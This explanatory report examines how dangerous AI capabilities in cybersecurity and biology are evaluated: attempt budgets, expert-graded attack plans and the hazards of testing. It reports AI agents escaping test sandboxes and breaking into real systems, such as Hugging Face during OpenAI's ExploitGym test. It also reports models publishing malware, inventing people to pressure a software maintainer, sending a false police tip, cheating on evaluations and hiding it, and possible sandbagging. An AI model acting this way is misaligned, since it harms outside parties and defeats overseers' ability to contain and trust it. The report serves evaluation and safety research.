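When people use the model, the result also depends on how well they use it. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues found that participants' total use over eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for a single attempt at The Last Ones. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because an automated agent rereads its own history at each turn, and the total includes every rereading. Even so, nobody in the trial used a model nearly as intensively as the automated tests do.

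The trial also limited what participants could learn about using the models. Their initial training covered general prompting techniques but included no examples from the study. They had access only during four-hour sessions and were not allowed to study the tasks at home, whereas an attacker could practise every evening for months.

Heavier users were not significantly more successful at cell culture, but this is weak evidence that heavier use doesn't help. The estimated odds ratio was 1.39 in favour of heavier use, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so the data are compatible with a large benefit or a modest harm. Heavier use also doesn't imply better use, since someone who keeps asking vague questions will use a lot of tokens too. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

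### Too few attempts

If a model fails five runs out of five, its true success rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. A model with that rate would fail five times in a row about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). After 12 failures out of 12, the upper limit is still 22% (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

Real tests sometimes use as few as five runs. In its April comparison on The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute gave four of the older models only five runs each at the full budget, and none of them finished. Their partial progress is more informative than the lack of completed runs. No model averaged more than 16 of the 32 steps, so a true completion rate near 45% seems very unlikely. Testers lose this evidence if they record only success or failure.

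An attacker may also be able to keep trying. A model with a 22% success rate has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. So 12 test runs could miss a capability that would be quite useful to someone who can fail repeatedly without getting caught.

An early obstacle makes the shortage of data worse. If only one run in five gets past the opening stage, ten runs provide an average of two attempts at the later stages. If both attempts fail, the results are still compatible with a success rate of up to 78% on those stages. When Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-computing part of Cooling Tower, the runs provided no evidence about its ability to attack the industrial equipment.

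### Remedies and their limits

Testers can keep raising the budget until results stop improving, and publish the results at every budget they tried. AISI is trying to define a minimum informative budget by checking when a model stops solving new tasks as it gets more tokens. Irregular has proposed measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure is high at first because small budgets produce few successes, then falls as the budget grows, and rises again once extra tokens mostly prolong hopeless runs. Its lowest point is a good guide to what a cost-conscious criminal would spend, but a government intent on one particular target might spend much more.

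Testers can improve the agent software by tuning it to the task, but software that suits one model may handicap another and make their scores harder to compare. If testers tune it on the same simulated network they use for the final test, the score may also overstate how well the model would do on other networks.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing less restricted versions of a model, which may also have extra training in the skills of concern. These versions refuse less often, but they may still sandbag by agreeing to a request and then deliberately doing the work badly.

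Participants could get longer training, with practice on problems like those in the study. METR lists teaching novices to get the most out of new models as an unsolved problem for future trials. If the threat model concerns novices, the training should also be limited, because participants would no longer be novices after several months of coaching.

To learn about the later stages of an attack, testers can start some runs partway through and give the model the access it would have gained by succeeding earlier. These runs are no longer end to end. The model starts from a tidy position, whereas in a real attack it might have reached the same point with few tokens left and a confused record of what it had done.

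**Safety margins.** The Forum suggests leaving a margin for later techniques and treating a result as valid only for a limited time. The gains between the two versions of Mythos Preview show that changes to the model itself are another reason to do both. The Forum says developers don't yet have a reliable way to confirm that a later version has stayed close to the one they tested.

It's hard to decide how large a margin should be. In the 32-step example, five points on a component score separate a model that completes the attack about a tenth of the time from one that completes it about half the time, so a five-point margin can be less cautious than it sounds. With retries, the same five points could make almost no difference.

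### When testers help too much

Testers who correct for all of this may give the model more help than an attacker would have. In the Zero Energy test, for example, the models had an accidental head start and no cyber safeguards blocking them.

Feedback can be a less obvious form of help. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of the model's answers was correct. That is reasonable when the attacker can check each answer, as with a password, but a novice with a dozen suggested fixes for a failed experiment may have no quick way to tell which one is right. When the researchers scored only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks. On HealthBench, models sometimes reached a good answer and then abandoned it.

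Attackers can often afford a large token budget. The median successful run on Zero Energy cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Constantin, and Thesis9 puts the cost of the fastest successful run at about $50. Few criminals who could profit from a break-in would find these runs too expensive.

The Forum distinguishes easily fixed faults, such as a bad prompt, from limitations that only some attackers could overcome and from real limits of the model. It makes sense to fix the easy faults in every test, but to overcome other limitations only when the attacker in the threat model could do so too. McFadyen and colleagues note that results at small budgets are informative about poorly resourced attackers and results at large budgets about well-resourced ones. A developer worried about both needs to test at both budgets, because the same model may be below the threshold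 for one kind of attacker and above it for the other.

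## Can experts score written attack plans instead?

In May 1964, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, began paying three physicists to try to design one. They had just finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons. They could use only unclassified information, with some basic technical and computing support. The laboratory called the exercise the Nth Country Experiment because it wanted to know how easily one more country could get the bomb. The experiment ended in April 1967, after three person-years of work. According to a heavily redacted summary, Livermore's weapons experts apparently found the design credible.

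The physicists didn't have to obtain nuclear material or build anything, and there was no second team to compare them with. Recent studies of AI also use expert-scored plans, which nobody carries out, but they add a control group. Some participants write a plan for a whole pathway with help from a model, while others do so with only the internet. Specialists then grade the plans against a rubric, a list of what a good plan must contain, ideally without knowing which writers had the model.

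Scoring a written attack plan is a middle option between a component battery and a full run. The writer has to choose a route and make sure each step produces what the next one needs, but a mistake affects the score only if a grader notices it.

### RAND's red teams

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise that the think tank RAND ran in 2023. Twelve teams of three played malicious groups planning a biological attack in one of four scenarios, including a doomsday cult and a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model, with each team using a different one. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

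Four biology specialists and four security specialists scored the plans for feasibility from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND multiplied the biological and operational scores and took the square root, which penalises a lopsided plan. A plan with scores of 5 and 1 gets 2.2 overall, while a plan with two 3s gets 3.0. One team with a model scored 4.5 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, because it built its plan on mistaken biological assumptions. Its overall score was 2.4, compared with 3.6 for the internet-only team in the same scenario.

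Plans written with a model averaged 3.30 and plans written without one averaged 3.52, a difference that isn't statistically significant (P = 0.64). Based on the published team scores, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 points lower with a model to 0.8 points higher. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the study can't rule out a moderate one. No plan reached 7, the lowest satisfactory score.

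The models also had their usual safeguards. One refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the internet. The study is therefore better evidence about the public products of 2023 than about what the underlying models could do.

RAND added three more teams with different backgrounds, two of which had the same scenario and the same model. One had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and scored 1.25, the lowest of all 15 teams. The other was expert in getting around models' refusals, and scored 5.24, the highest. Mouton and colleagues credit the higher score to the team's careful reading of the scientific literature rather than its use of the model. When teams differ by four points for reasons unrelated to AI, it is hard to detect a half-point effect in a study of 12 teams.

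### OpenAI's five written tasks

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), by Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues, tested individuals instead of teams. Fifty participants had doctorates in biology and professional laboratory experience, and 50 were at student level. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone spent roughly 20 to 30 minutes on each of five written tasks, one for each stage from choosing a biological agent to releasing it.

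A specialist in biological threats graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. A second specialist confirmed the grades, and an automated grader checked them again. The average gains from GPT-4, on ten-point scales, were:

| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.88 | +0.25 |
| Completeness | +0.82 | +0.41 |

None of these gains is statistically significant after OpenAI corrects for the number of comparisons it made. OpenAI notes that the accuracy gain would have been significant if total accuracy had been the only measure. It adds that conventional significance tests are designed to avoid false alarms, while in this field a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm.

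The experts seem to have benefited more than the students, but they also had a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions. The students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards, so we can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of refusals in this study.

The five tasks cover the stages of an attack, but each concerns a different agent and process, so the answers don't form a plan. The study is a component battery with written answers, and it can't show whether a model helps people join the steps together.

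### Anthropic's acquisition plans

Anthropic returned to grading whole plans in a trial for the Claude Opus 4 system card of May 2025. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte scored the plans, and Anthropic reports averages of 25% for the internet group, 42% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% with Claude Opus 4. Every participant still made critical errors.

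Opus 4 therefore multiplied the score by about 2.5. Anthropic had decided that a multiple of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that one of five or more would mean significant additional risk. It considered 2.5 too close to 2.8 to rule out concern, and the result contributed to its precautionary decision to activate stronger safeguards.

These limits have two weaknesses. The internet group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have been only a fourfold improvement, and no model could have reached the upper limit. The ratio also depends heavily on the internet group's score, which Anthropic gives as 25% plus or minus 13 points. If that is a margin of error on the average, the true average could be anywhere from 12% to 38%, and Opus 4's multiple anywhere from 5.3 to 1.7.

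Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presents the trial as an update to RAND's null result and stresses how much models had improved since 2023. That improvement probably explains much of the change in results. But Anthropic had also removed the safeguards that hindered RAND's teams and used different participants and a different rubric, so the two studies can't show how much of the change came from better models.

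The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven developers and reports a trial of this kind only for Anthropic.

### Counting fatal errors

Anthropic's later trials used better-qualified participants and a narrower task, which covered only the laboratory part of an attack. Biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or defence wrote a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders scored each protocol on a 96-point rubric and separately checked 18 places where a single error would make the whole procedure fail.

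| Model assisting the participants | Days allowed | Average critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | 4.3 |

The trend is downward, but the different time limits make neighbouring rows hard to compare. Opus 4.6 may look worse than Opus 4.5 only because its users had one less day.

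In the Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic said it would treat an average below 4.5 failures, or a doubling of the control group's score, as an important warning sign. Opus 4.5 triggered neither warning, though it came close to the second by scoring 1.97 times as high as the control group. With the next model, Anthropic consulted experts and lowered the limit to 1.8 failures, which it said better reflects how hard it is to carry out a complex protocol in practice. Opus 4.6 would not have crossed either limit, but Mythos Preview, at 4.3 failures, would have crossed the old one.

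There is a reasonable argument for the stricter standard. If each of the 18 places had an independent 25% chance of an error, for an average of 4.5, only about one protocol in 180 would have no critical failures (0.75¹⁸ ≈ 0.006). At an average of 1.8, about 15% would have none (0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.15). The real shares are probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in the weaker protocols. Even at 15%, the warning seems to come late. Anthropic also changed the limit after the first results were in, whereas Gekker and colleagues want thresholds settled beforehand.

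Anthropic reports that participants using Mythos Preview did significantly better than an internet-only group, although that group had only six people. The best protocol had two critical failures, and nobody produced a complete one. Anthropic also had the model write five protocols by itself, which averaged 4.0 failures. On this task, biologists with doctorates seem to have added little to what the model could do alone.

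### The newest assessments

More recent assessments focus on whether models can help a well-resourced team develop new weapons, which requires judgement as well as knowledge of published methods. In one trial, ten biologists with doctorates had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic scenario with Mythos Preview. Graders found no plan that was both substantially improved by the model and likely to succeed. In separate sessions, more than a dozen specialists rated the model's help from 0 to 4. The median was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Nobody gave it a 4, the rating for rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert.

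In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was still below the company's threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic reached the same verdict on the next version, Mythos 5.1. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment on the forum LessWrong, agrees with the verdict but criticises the evidence for it. Most of the case rests on models failing to show good judgement in exercises that experts grade subjectively. These may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. With so few graders, one or two unusually strict or generous ones could change the results considerably. The review also objects that Anthropic doesn't appear to have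 asked any outside organisation to check its conclusion about chemical and biological risks.

### Do the graders agree, and are they right?

RAND's eight graders broadly agreed from the start. They first scored each plan independently, then met for two days. At the meeting, the graders who had given a plan its lowest and highest scores explained their reasons, and everyone scored it again. Most scores changed only modestly, so Mouton and colleagues suggest that future studies could discuss only the major disagreements.

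The formal process lowered plan scores by more than half a point on average, over twice the 0.22-point difference between the groups with and without models. This didn't bias the main comparison, because all 12 teams went through the same process. But the top-scoring extra team skipped it and had only four graders, so its lead is probably somewhat exaggerated.

Rubrics can also drift. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5 reports an average score of 0.67 and 5.8 critical failures for that model on the protocol task, while the card for Opus 4.6 reports 0.61 and 5.6 for Opus 4.5. Regrading might explain the change. The differences are small, but small differences can decide a result, as when a score of 1.97 falls below a threshold of 2.

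Even perfect agreement among graders wouldn't show that they were right. Specialists who trained on the same literature may share a mistaken belief about which step is hard. A failed laboratory experiment can correct such a belief, but nobody carries out these plans, so the graders never find out which of their judgements were wrong.

### Fluent plans and the one decisive error

Language models are good at writing plans that look competent. In RAND's study, one team said it had been "successful getting the information" it needed from its model, but then got the lowest score of the 12 main teams. In Anthropic's sessions with Mythos Preview, specialists complained that the model presented speculation as confidently as established procedure, proposed over-engineered methods instead of simple ones, and elaborated on flawed ideas without challenging them. Several thought it was most helpful where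 the user knew least. One of them pointed out that this might be partly an illusion, since people are bad at spotting errors outside their own field.

The same problem can affect graders. A biologist may catch an error in cell culture but miss one in logistics, so it helps to have specialists in both. Blinding also helps, although a grader may still recognise a model's style.

A rubric that awards a point for each relevant detail will favour longer answers. OpenAI noticed that participants with GPT-4 wrote more, and suspected that the extra length explained some of their gain in completeness. People who search the internet often leave out details they found, while a model includes them automatically. The difference in scores may therefore overstate the difference in what participants knew.

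A long and mostly correct plan can also get a high score despite an error that would ruin it. Participants using Opus 4 in Anthropic's acquisition trial averaged 63%, even though all of them made critical errors. Scoring can account for such errors in several ways. OpenAI's accuracy rubric gave no credit for advanced steps if the participant had missed a preliminary one. RAND's square-root formula stops a strong half of a plan from making up for a hopeless half. Anthropic's separate count of critical failures is probably the most informative, because it also shows where the plans go wrong.

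But an error that graders mark as critical may not stop a real attack, because an attacker who notices it can try again. If the failures are obvious and the materials are cheap, an average of four critical failures might delay the work by only a few months. Counting critical failures gives these errors the same weight as ones that stay hidden until the end, so it would help if graders also recorded how likely an attacker would be to notice and fix each error.

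### Practical skill

Anthropic stresses that a large gap between protocol and execution would remain even after a perfect score, because the procedure is difficult for experts too. Obtaining materials and avoiding discovery are also harder to do than to plan. A plan can earn credit for a sensible answer to these problems, but that answer might fail in practice if a supplier became suspicious. In RAND's exercise, one team avoided some of the hardest biology by proposing to have someone else acquire the agent. Its plan scored well, but nobody tested whether such a supplier existed or would keep quiet.

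People can also overestimate the gap between planning and execution. In Anthropic's 2024 laboratory pilot, all eight participants did surprisingly well at basic procedures, with or without Claude. With such simple tasks and so few participants, the pilot provides little evidence about virology, but it is a reason not to assume that a lack of practical skill will always stop someone who has a good plan.

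### The plans are dangerous too

The better a plan is, the more harm it could do if it leaked. A participant who writes a workable plan also learns how to make one, and graders have to read it. Component tasks rarely pose as much risk, because each answer covers only one step.

This is why OpenAI gave each of its five tasks a different biological agent. Nobody could combine the answers into a single weapon, and no participant learned a whole pathway. OpenAI also kept the study to 100 people, partly to limit how many would be exposed to the information, which reduced its statistical power. But because the tasks were unrelated, the study couldn't test whether the steps fit together, which is what distinguishes a whole plan from a battery. To test that, an assessor has to ask for a document in which the steps do fit together, or choose a harmless goal that requires similar planning.

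### When is a plan score worth having?

Scoring written plans adds most to a battery when evaluators are unsure whether a model can choose and connect steps. A model may correctly answer separate questions about three stages of a project, but then write a plan whose method for the first stage makes the third impossible. The battery wouldn't reveal this mistake, but a competent grader reading the plan might notice it within an hour.

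The score is also more informative about some attackers than others. A well-funded team may already have laboratories and skilled staff but could lack the judgement to pick a workable approach, which is close to what a plan tests. For a novice, the quality of the plan may matter less than whether they can follow it and recognise when something has gone wrong. Testing that requires people to carry out the work, as they did in the Active Site trial.

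Epoch AI argues that poor scores on biology benchmarks are reassuring while good ones are ambiguous. The same applies to written attack plans. If specialists with an unrestricted model and plenty of time can't write a coherent plan, an unskilled attacker with the same model probably can't either. If they can write one, the assessor still doesn't know how many people could carry it out.

Cybersecurity testers usually have less reason to stop at a plan. They can let the model try its plan for entering a network on a simulated one, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the written plan. Expert scoring is most useful where carrying out the plan would be illegal or too dangerous, as it was for Livermore's three physicists and still is for the final steps of a biological attack.

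## What dangers does the testing itself create?

Testing a cyberattack on a simulated network is safe only if the model stays inside that network. In 2026, several models got out and attacked real people and companies. Harm to outsiders is the best documented hazard of testing, but a test can also produce dangerous knowledge or tools, cause a laboratory accident, or lead to leaks.

### Tests that reached real systems

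The most serious case involved ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. In July, agents taking this test at OpenAI broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it had never planned to release. The agents copied four private code repositories and used other people's accounts on four other services. They also worked through a system that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone on the internet, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

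OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several missed warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. An alert on 27 June led responders to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity disabled a piece of supporting software. OpenAI blocked the flaw they had used, told the software's maker and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The next day, agents got out through a different flaw. OpenAI didn't connect its tests with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it. OpenAI then shut ExploitGym down and paused some of its training for two weeks.

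The news led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models were working on capture-the-flag puzzles in an environment run by Irregular. They were told that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In one puzzle, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed.

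AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges in July. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

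Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went wrong in this way, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. A fresh run of Mythos 5 wouldn't necessarily have a one-in-five chance of doing the same, because some agents found and reused what earlier ones had left online.

The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) are milder. Claude had used a basic flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data and on its own web tool, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal impact. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models, and filling in a form takes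 no hacking skill, so testers can't assume that only the strongest models need watching.

### Are only full runs hazardous?

Component tests can cause this kind of trouble too. Of these cyber tests, only AISI's simulated a whole attack. ExploitGym and the capture-the-flag puzzles consist of component tasks, yet OpenAI's agents carried out most of an intrusion pathway to cheat on a test of a single step.

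The agents' access explains these cases better than the length of their tasks does. A model answering virology questions without tools can't break into anything, however many questions it gets, while an agent that can send traffic to the internet might break into something even during a puzzle that should take ten minutes. Access has to include anything the agent can reach by breaking something, since OpenAI's test environment had no direct connection to the internet.

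The length of a run still matters somewhat, because a longer run gives an agent more time to look for a way out. OpenAI blames the incident on a combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long runs and messages between agents. But testers run component tasks far more often. A thousand one-hour puzzles involve 1,000 hours of agent activity, while ten 20-hour simulations involve 200. If the risk per hour were the same, the battery would be about five times as likely to cause an incident. The risk per hour may rise during a long run, because the agent can build on what it has already found. In the OpenAI and AISI incidents, though, agents also built on discoveries from other runs, so puzzles that were supposed to start fresh didn't always do so.

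The danger also depends on the model. OpenAI used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to build a simulation that tempts a model to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. However, the AI Security Institute found in September that in its own simulations, Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. A model that attempts no attacks in one simulation may do so in another, so a good result on either test doesn't make containment unnecessary.

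### Cheating and the score

A week before AISI discovered its incident, it published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which covers prohibited shortcuts in its cyber tests. Every model tested attempted them at least some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that weren't the target, or probed the testing software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4, one of five models tested, attempted to cheat in 14.1% of its runs. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones. AISI treats its rates as minimums because its automated monitor can miss cases.

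Undetected cheating inflates a model's score. Suppose a model can solve 40% of a battery's tasks without cheating and cheats successfully on 14% of the rest. It will score about 48% (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.14 ≈ 0.48), which could put it over a cut-off it would otherwise have missed. In a set of ten end-to-end runs, one undetected cheat adds ten percentage points.

Throwing out every run in which the model took a shortcut can make the score too low, because AISI's definition of a shortcut covers different kinds of conduct. Looking up a puzzle's solution doesn't show that a model could attack a real company's network, which has no answer key. Breaking into an off-limits machine may show exactly the skill the assessor is worried about. The Hugging Face break-in is worthless as an ExploitGym result, but it's strong evidence that the models could attack real, defended systems. Testers should record what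 the model did as well as whether it broke the rules.

Testers can't rely on models to report their own cheating. When asked, models often failed to admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI's staff read the records of runs before publishing capability results, and to their knowledge no successful cheat has got into those results. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has also found agents cheating and built a tool to search old records for it. This checking takes time and doesn't always make a result reliable. AISI says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

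The same conduct can endanger people outside the test. In one AISI evaluation, a set-up error had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt failed, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

### Real flaws and working attacks

Some tests produce dangerous tools even when they go as planned. When Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra, the model found a previously unknown flaw in the latest release of a widely used database system. It also found a way for an app on an up-to-date phone to change or delete text messages without permission. It built a working attack for each.

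Testers who learn of such a flaw have a duty to tell whoever can fix it. The usual practice in computer security is to report flaws privately and withhold the details until users have had a chance to update. Irregular is reporting the flaws and has published only general descriptions. OpenAI also reported the flaws its agents had used to escape. Until a fix is out, the record of the run contains instructions for a real attack, so testers have to guard it as carefully as they guard the model.

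This duty also depends more on the target than on the length of the test. A 32-step attack on a fictional company may involve only planted or long-known weaknesses, while a single challenge against a current browser can uncover a flaw that affects millions of people.

### Laboratories and leaks

In physical work, using safer substitutes for dangerous materials limits the damage an accident could do. The virus in the Active Site trial couldn't reproduce by itself, so a spill shouldn't have started an outbreak, although beginners can still hurt themselves with ordinary equipment and chemicals. The skills the trial's novices gained are harder to contain, because some would carry over to work with a dangerous virus. Testing a model alone on troubleshooting questions doesn't train anyone unless the answers leak.

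Testing can also leak unprotected models, because outside testers often need access to a version with fewer safeguards, and anyone who steals that access gets the model without its filters. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examined these arrangements for the British defence think tank RUSI in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. According to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, they found that there was no common framework and that access varied widely between companies and countries. They still recommend that security concerns not delay safety-critical testing.

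A lapse outside testing illustrates the risk. A few contractors for Anthropic's data suppliers obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Claude Mythos Preview, running without the filters that block dangerous biology requests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic closed the gap within 90 minutes of learning about it, weeks after it had opened.

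Agents can also pick up information about the people testing them. AISI put one in an isolated environment in April, and it worked out the institute's name, the identity of a human operator and a timeline of some of the research. If an agent like that had internet access, it could pass the information on.

### What isolation costs

AISI used to allow internet access by default on its cyber ranges, and now requires a reason for it. It is also adding monitors that can block an action during a run, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out similar rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Under these rules, prompts must state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), because a claim such as "You do not have internet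 access" can be false. The rules still allow tests that need the internet. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations in October.

Isolating the test machines from the internet interferes little with most component tasks, because everything the model needs can be on those machines. It interferes more with a full run, because real intruders download tools, look things up and read about the company they are attacking. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could fetch tools. A model that fails without those tools may be under-elicited rather than incapable.

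Testers can provide stored copies of tools and web pages, and simulated employees for the model to deceive. But they have to guess what the model will need, as the writers of component tasks do. A small, controlled opening to the outside isn't necessarily safe either. OpenAI's agents escaped through the software meant to give them approved packages without an internet connection.

Realism also creates a safety risk, because as simulations improve, a model will more easily mistake a real company for part of the exercise. During one of Anthropic's puzzles, Mythos 5 recognised that publishing its malicious software would be wrong if the internet was real. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

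Live monitoring keeps a test more realistic than cutting the connection does, but it can stop a run that would have succeeded. Testers shouldn't count stopped runs as evidence that the model lacks the capability. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in the year's incidents: "You just don't test without monitoring." In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research defended AISI's experiment as "good science and reasonable practice".

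Both could be right. Internet access made AISI's test more realistic, and a purpose-built monitor might have stopped the agents sooner without removing that access. But a sealed network doesn't depend on detecting an attack before it does damage, as a monitor does. Isolation therefore seems the better default, with exceptions for full runs in which the outside world is part of what is being tested. Isolating tests won't prevent everything described in Anthropic's October report, which also covers Claude's ordinary use inside the company.

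## What does each design cost, and how long do its results stay comparable?

Whether full runs cost much more than component batteries, as people usually assume, depends on whether you compare the cost of building a test, using it on another model, or replacing it once it has become too easy.

### Building the test

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which was more than one biology question set and less than another, according to a comparison by Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial and wrote about it for METR. Righetti estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and gives $2.9 million for LAB-Bench.

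The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has bought both kinds of test for AISI. It paid £400,000 for a suite of automated chemistry and biology benchmarks, according to DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2024), a contract notice. A short laboratory trial, in which people worked with a search engine, a language model or a human expert, cost £210,281, about half as much (DSIT's *Human Uplift Studies* (2024)). The following year DSIT signed a £950,000 contract for more questions, expert baselines and grading, plus some support for human studies (DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025)).

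In cybersecurity, the full runs cost more than the component tests, though not always by much. DSIT (2025) paid £545,000 for capture-the-flag tests of individual skills, £590,500 for ranges imitating critical infrastructure, and £999,600 for ranges imitating company networks. The last contract also required a working solution to each task, an automatic grader and human baselines.

These comparisons are rough because the contracts cover different amounts of work. A test's size seems to affect its cost at least as much as its design does. The Active Site trial cost roughly seven times as much as DSIT's, but it had 153 people working in a laboratory for eight weeks.

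Righetti thinks a shortage of good staff, especially people who can run operations, holds back trials like Active Site's more than cost does. That trial took four people more than a year. People who can build ranges are also scarce, and AISI took five months to design, build and secure the Zero Energy range.

Future cyber ranges will probably cost more. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in the RAND report *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that tests now need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They expect such tests to be "significantly more complex and expensive to construct".

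### Testing one more model

Once a range exists, reusing it is cheap. At the median of $168 per successful run, 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would cost about $2,000. Eleven runs of GPT-6 Astra, at $429 each, would cost about $4,700. A weaker model could cost more, because a run that never reaches the goal continues until the budget runs out. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days, from 10 to 13 November, according to Constantin.

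Repeating a human trial for a new model means paying for most of the labour again. In the Active Site trial, 153 people could each work for up to 156 hours, or almost 24,000 hours in total. RAND's exercise with written attack plans allowed its 12 main teams up to 2,880 hours between them, not counting grading. The same people can't simply return for the next model, because they have already practised the task. The cost of testing another model therefore depends mainly on whether people take part, and much less on whether the test covers one step or the whole pathway.

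Righetti points out that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there. That is true if participants can choose among several models, as they could in the Active Site trial, but the trial then measures the benefit of having the whole selection. Measuring two models separately requires a group for each, though both can be compared with the same control group. With 77 people in each group, this three-group trial needs 231 participants, while two separate trials need 308.

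Securing the test environment is another running cost, which can be large and which a battery of written questions avoids. After its July incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and put several teams to work on security. It could resume most evaluation activity only around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

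### The cost of a year's use

A test that costs twice as much to build can be the better buy if it stays useful more than twice as long. An automated test costs so little to run that its yearly cost is roughly the building cost divided by its useful life in years. A trial's useful life is how long its result remains a fair guide to current models, after which someone has to repeat the trial.

| Test and building cost | Useful for 6 months | Useful for 1 year | Useful for 2 years |
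|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, $0.4m | $0.8m a year | $0.4m | $0.2m |
| LAB-Bench, $2.9m | $5.8m | $2.9m | $1.45m |
| Active Site trial, $1.9m | $3.8m | $1.9m | $0.95m |
| DSIT's capture-the-flag tests, £0.55m | £1.1m | £0.55m | £0.27m |
| DSIT's company-network ranges, £1.0m | £2.0m | £1.0m | £0.5m |

Righetti argues that benchmarks lose much of their cost advantage because models beat most of them within months. The argument holds for LAB-Bench, which would have to last about 18 months to be as cheap per year as an annual trial at Active Site's price, but not for the Virology Capabilities Test, which would have to last only two and a half months.

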